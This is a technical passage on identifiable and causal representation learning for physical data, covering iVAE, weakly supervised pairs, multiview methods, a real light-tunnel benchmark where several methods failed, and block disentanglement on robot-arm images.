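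In a test with two qubits, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues found the same dependence on the experiments. Each action was one of 15 standard measurements, and its outcome was a single number. VAIR had 15 latents, and each became active for one measurement and recorded the corresponding coordinate of the state. Nautrup and colleagues' decoders had needed these coordinates in groups, so the coordinates stayed mixed. A different choice of measurements would have given different latents.

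The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) raises a related objection to representations learned from an agent's actions. In physics the possible actions depend on the apparatus, so the review considers them less fundamental than the agent's goals. It presents the questions in Nautrup and colleagues' method as a related alternative. But a representation learned from questions can also leave quantities combined, as with the product of the charges.

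In one respect, requiring different experiments is less demanding than requiring uncorrelated samples. The theorem requires tests that involve different quantities, but it still applies when mass and charge are correlated across the particles. However, the experimenter has to run several tests on the same particle, or on identical copies of it. Designing a test that responds to one unknown quantity and not to another also takes some physical insight.

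VAIR's noise levels show which experiments need a latent, which gives some information about it even if it has no familiar name. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) distinguishes between understanding how a model's parts affect its output and connecting those parts to existing physical knowledge. The noise levels help with the first task. For the second, Nautrup and colleagues plotted the latents against known quantities, and they expect harder problems to need additional methods.

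All of these tests used simulated systems with known answers, and the researchers chose the experiments. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues propose that a reinforcement-learning agent could instead choose the actions that best separate the latents. The microscopy system in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) already adapts its quantities to the scientific question. An AI agent decides which physical distinctions matter and defines calculations that extract them from several measurements, so the quantities come from its reasoning rather than from a theorem about latents.

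AI agents also have difficulty carrying out experiments. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests agents that control a robot arm in a simulated laboratory, with experiments in mechanics, electricity, optics, thermal physics and chemistry. On five tasks, three agents succeeded at most 20% of the time when they controlled the arm themselves, and at least 70% of the time when the simulator performed every operation for them. Giving them the experimental method did not improve their results when they still had to perform the operations. Even when the simulator performed the operations, the agents were not rigorous in using one measurement to plan the next.

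## Learning from interventions, time and extra views, and a test on real optics

Running several experiments on the same particle can replace the independence assumption. Other methods use a label for the conditions of each observation, pairs of observations that share some factors, recordings from several instruments, or deliberate changes to the factors. In each case, mixtures of the factors behave differently from the factors themselves, so the data can rule out the mixtures.

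### A label for the conditions

iVAE (identifiable VAE), from Khemakhem and colleagues, needs a second observed variable c, such as the time, a class label or the batch that an observation came from. It has a different prior for each value of c:

p(z | c) = p(z₁ | c) × … × p(zₙ | c)

The latents have to be independent within each condition, but they can be correlated across the whole dataset, for example if the particles in one batch tend to have both more mass and more charge than those in another.

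Suppose mass m and charge q are independent standard Gaussians in the first batch. Their scaled sum and difference, u = (m + q)/√2 and v = (m − q)/√2, are then also independent, so we can't tell from this batch which pair is right. In a second batch, the standard deviation of m doubles, so its variance is 4, and the distribution of q stays the same. Then u and v each have a variance of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6, so they violate the prior, which m and q still satisfy. If both standard deviations had doubled, u and v would still be independent, and the second batch would not distinguish the pairs either.

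The theorem allows any conditional distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. If k parameters describe the distribution of each of the n latents, the data must contain at least nk + 1 conditions, and the parameters must change across these conditions in sufficiently different ways. Two Gaussian factors need five conditions if their means and variances both vary, or three if only the variances vary. Different factor values must also produce different observations, apart from any added noise. The latents then match the factors, except that their order may differ and each may be transformed separately.

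Gaussian factors are an exception if only their means change. Suppose every variance is 1, and the average mass and charge are (0, 0) in the first batch, (2, 0) in the second and (0, 2) in the third. Then u and v are also independent with variance 1 in every batch, and only their means change between batches. iVAE could not find the right axes from any number of such batches.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on five simulated sources whose distributions changed across 40 time segments. Given the segment labels, iVAE reached a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while a plain VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover them. They also used iVAE on brain scans to infer which parts of the hippocampal region influence each other. Two of the inferred links were anatomically impossible as direct connections, though both corresponded to indirect effects. The true sources in the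 brain scans are unknown, so this is only indirect evidence that the model found them. In a corrigendum, they withdrew their claim that the theorem also covers discrete observations, because the proof contained an error.

### Pairs of observations

A pair of observations can replace the label if some factors have the same value in both. For example, two particles might have the same mass m but different charges q, in which case u and v both differ between them. A model that uses u and v can't reproduce data in which exactly one quantity has the same value in both observations of every pair.

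Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that such pairs identify the factors even if nobody knows which factors changed. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and that the same known number of them changes in each pair. It also requires that, for every factor, there are two pairs in which it is the only factor unchanged in both. With five factors, at least two must therefore change in each pair, because if only one changed, any two pairs would share at least three unchanged factors.

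Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, averages the two posteriors of each latent that seems unchanged, so that the latent can hold only one value for the pair. A latent counts as unchanged if the KL divergence between its two posteriors is below a threshold, set halfway between the largest and smallest divergences across the latents. If three latents have divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 3.1 nats, the threshold is 1.6, so the first two count as unchanged. The rest of the objective, including the factorised prior, is the same as β-VAE's.

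Locatello and colleagues studied more than 15,000 models on five datasets and found that pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably on several of the datasets. They could also choose good models without using the true factors, which the earlier study of unsupervised models had found no reliable way to do.

Neighbouring video frames can supply such pairs if, for instance, some joints of a robot arm move while others stay still. A particle's mass and charge don't change between frames, so someone would have to supply pairs of particles known to share one of the two. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) also considers pairs labelled only by which object has more of some factor, since it is often easier to see which of two objects is larger than to measure either. A balance gives the same kind of information about mass.

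### Several views

Two instruments can also record the same event. Suppose a camera's image depends on a lamp's colour and a filter's angle, and a second instrument responds only to the colour. Training requires the two instruments' encoders to output the same latents while keeping as much information as possible. These latents can't contain the angle, because the second instrument doesn't measure it.

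*Data augmentations in self-supervised learning isolate content* (2021) proves that, under suitable conditions, pairs of views identify the block of factors that they share, even if the factors depend on each other. The factors within the block can still be mixed. Isolating one factor requires views that share only that factor, much as VAIR isolates a latent if it is the only one that a group of experiments shares.

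### Factors that influence each other

Causal representation learning, which *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) set out as a research programme, drops the assumption that factors are independent. Some factors may cause others, as when the temperature of the oil around a spring affects how strongly the oil damps it. The distribution of the factors is then

p(z) = p(z₁ | parents of z₁) × … × p(zₙ | parents of zₙ)

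where a factor's parents are the factors that directly influence it. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, describe this task as harder than ICA or disentanglement, which assume independent latents.

Researchers in this field still assume independence, but between mechanisms rather than variables. A mechanism is the process that sets one factor given its parents. The principle of independent causal mechanisms, as stated in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), is that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another. For example, heating the laboratory changes the oil's temperature and therefore the damping, but not how damping depends on temperature.

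An intervention changes one or more of these mechanisms. A hard intervention removes the influence of a factor's parents. For example, a thermostat can control the oil's temperature so that it no longer depends on the weather. A soft intervention changes the mechanism but can leave some of the parents' influence in place.

Knowing that each intervention changes only one factor can resolve cases that iVAE can't. Of the three batches above that differ only in their means, the second changes only the mass and the third changes only the charge. In terms of u and v, each of these two batches changes both latents. Allowing only one change per batch therefore favors m and q over u and v.

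These guarantees generally assume unlimited data and enough different interventions. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies what is possible with few environments and limited samples, but only for linear models.

### A light tunnel with five known controls

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on synthetic data generated to fit their own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a real device instead. The device, called a light tunnel, is a long chamber with a lamp at one end, a camera, and two polarising filters that can rotate. The five factors to recover are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarisers. Other sensors measure the lamp's electric current, the polarisers' angles, and the light at three positions.

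The physics is simple. Pixel values rise almost in proportion to the lamp's brightness until the camera is overexposed. The polarisers multiply the light that reaches the camera by roughly

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂)

which is 1 if the angles are equal and 0.25 if they differ by 60 degrees. The dimming is slightly different for each colour, so the image also changes colour when the polarisers are nearly perpendicular.

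This formula depends only on the difference between the angles, so the images must show the individual angles in subtler ways, perhaps through reflections from the polarisers' frames. The images do contain the information, since a small network trained with labels on 5,000 images explained 97.6% of the variance in the controls on new images from the dataset used for the first two methods below, and 91.4% on the dataset used for the third.

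Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. They repeated every test on a noiseless simulator, which computes sensor readings from physical formulas and generates images with a small neural network. They programmed the controls to influence each other, so the factors were dependent. None of the three methods relies on independent factors, so the tests measure how well some proposed replacements for that assumption work on real data, but provide little evidence about β-VAE's prior.

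The contrastive method (Buchholz et al., 2023) learns from interventions. It received 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 more for each of five interventions, each shifting the average of one control. The multiview method (Yao et al., 2024) looks for factors that different instruments share. CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022) learns from sequences labeled with the control the experimenter changed at each step.

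The table gives averages over five runs for the contrastive method and CITRIS. For CITRIS, it includes both how well each group of latents predicts its own control and the highest score for predicting another control.

| Measure | Real data | Simulator | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation with the controls | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph of influences | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
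| CITRIS: R² for the matching control | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for another control | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

The multiview method recovered the colours fairly well but not the angles, on both real and simulated data.

### Wrong assumptions and failed training

The contrastive method did well on the simulator, so it can learn this kind of relation between controls and images. Its implementation assumes that the same controls always produce the same image. In the real tunnel, the LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second and the sensors add noise, whose relative strength depends on the polarisers. Gamella and colleagues therefore conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise, possibly because noise makes it harder to detect what each intervention changed. However, the simulator also smooths out fine reflections, so noise is not the only difference. Tuning did not solve the problem,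 as average scores stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of settings.

Noise can't explain the multiview method's failure, because its results were about as poor without it. For this method, Gamella and colleagues divided the measurements into four views:

| View | Controls it depends on |
|---|---|
| Camera images | All five |
| Lamp current and the first two light sensors | Three colours |
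| First angle sensor | First polariser angle |
| Second angle sensor | Second polariser angle |

The camera and the first angle sensor share only the first angle, so their common latents should contain only that angle. Gamella and colleagues even specified which latents the views should share. With one of the best settings for colour, the latents shared by the camera and the second view explained 81%, 71% and 89% of the variance in red, green and blue. They also explained 65% of the variance in the second angle, which was correlated with the colours, while the latents meant for that angle explained only 27%.

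That result is odd because the second angle sensor's reading is almost perfectly proportional to the angle. The image encoder was also large enough, since the same network explained 99.3% of the variance in the angles when Gamella and colleagues trained it with labels. The failure must therefore lie in the training objective or in how training proceeded. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the image encoder never learned the faint traces of the angles.

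CITRIS also failed on both kinds of data, for reasons that remain unclear. It received a sequence of 100,000 images, most of them for training. The red brightness and the first angle changed at random, green followed red, and blue followed green. The second polariser turned towards the first whenever blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. CITRIS did no better with longer training, a different number of latents, or a fixed assignment of latents to controls.

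The original CITRIS researchers chose among trained models with a measure that requires the true factors. Gamella and colleagues left this measure out of their test because they considered it unrealistic. The omission probably did not cause the failure, since scores from earlier in training gave no sign that they had missed a better model.

The identifiability theorems could all still be correct, because they describe models that fit the data perfectly and meet every assumption. The contrastive method's assumptions did not fit the real tunnel, and the other two methods apparently never reached the solutions their theorems describe. Gamella and colleagues used the original code where possible and first checked that it worked on data like that in the original papers. But they could only test methods with available code, and other methods might do better.

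Success on this device wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere. The influences between the controls were also artificial, so the test can't show whether assumptions about causes hold in nature.

### Later experiments with the light tunnel

More recent work with the tunnel mostly starts from variables that someone has already measured or labelled:

- *CDFM* (2026) infers which measured variables influence which, and performs strongly.
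- *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) looks for the five controls among 11 measured variables that might affect an infrared sensor.
- *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the dataset from Gamella and colleagues' test, but predicts a sensor's reading from the lamp's settings.
- *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses the images, but to train predictors with known targets.

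Finding relations between known variables is a different problem from finding the variables in pixels, so these results don't resolve Gamella and colleagues' challenge. For the second, harder problem, *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated images and videos with known causes. These allow more varied tests but can't reproduce every kind of noise in a real instrument.

### Recovering a block of factors

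Interventions that can't isolate single factors may still separate a group of factors from the rest. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, prove a theorem of this kind and test the idea on images of a robot arm.

Their method compares the slope of the log probability before and after an intervention. If an intervention raises the average charge from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance at 1, the slope changes by 1 along charge and not at all along mass. Along u and v, it changes by 0.71 and −0.71. In general, the slope can change only along the affected factors and their parents. Training therefore favours latents for which the slope changes along as few coordinates as possible.

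The theorem covers the block of all factors that at least one intervention affects. Every parent of a factor in the block must also be in the block, and the changes in slope must together point in as many independent directions as the block has factors. Each intervention may affect several factors, and nobody has to know which ones. The observations must still be independent samples, and the total number of factors must be known. The latents for the block then contain exactly the information in its factors, but may mix those factors in any reversible way. For example, if the interventions affect mass and charge but not temperature, the model can separate mass and charge from temperature but may leave them mixed with each other.

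In the first test, the conditions were ideal: each intervention affected one joint of a simulated arm, and the images were independent. Here Acartürk and colleagues tried to recover every joint angle separately, from images taken by two virtual cameras. They compared their method with RoboPEPP, a network trained on labelled poses. The table converts the reported squared errors into typical errors in degrees:

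| Training | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 | Joint 5 | Joint 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions, no labels | 17 | 7 | 27 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| RoboPEPP, 1% of labels | 21 | 11 | 28 | 13 | 29 | 26 |
| RoboPEPP, 5% of labels | 16 | 7 | 21 | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| RoboPEPP, all labels | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Learning from interventions was about as accurate as learning from 6,500 labelled poses (5% of the dataset), though much less accurate than learning from all the labels. The comparison slightly favours learning from interventions, because the method also used 1,000 poses with known angles to set the scale of its latents after training.

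The second test used simulated video and broke most of the theorem's conditions. Neighbouring frames were nearly identical, moving one joint also moved others a little, and the model had more latents than the arm had joints. With 32 latents, the ones reserved for the block explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles when training penalised changes outside the block, and 23% when it did not. All 32 latents together explained 67% with the penalty and 77% without it, so the penalty concentrated the information in the block but also lost some of it. The score does not measure whether any latent matched a single joint.

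### Uses on scientific data

Biologists face a similar limit when they alter genes in single cells. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that real experiments leave many of the underlying variables unchanged in every condition, so theorems that require an intervention on each variable may not apply. Its method separates the variables that respond to the alterations from those that don't, instead of trying to recover each one separately.

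Yao and colleagues also cite applications to climate physics, ecology and biomedicine, and use real video from ecology experiments in their own work. They treat latents as measurements of the factors and ask which measurements a given task needs. To estimate the effect of a treatment, a researcher may have to correct for several background conditions, and a reversible mixture of them is enough for this.

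The treatment and the outcome need more than that. If a model recovers an outcome only up to an unknown nonlinear rescaling, its average can't be converted back into the original units, so the average effect can't be determined without further information. Similarly, a latent for mass can show which of two particles is heavier once someone knows whether it increases or decreases with mass, but not whether one is twice as heavy as the other.
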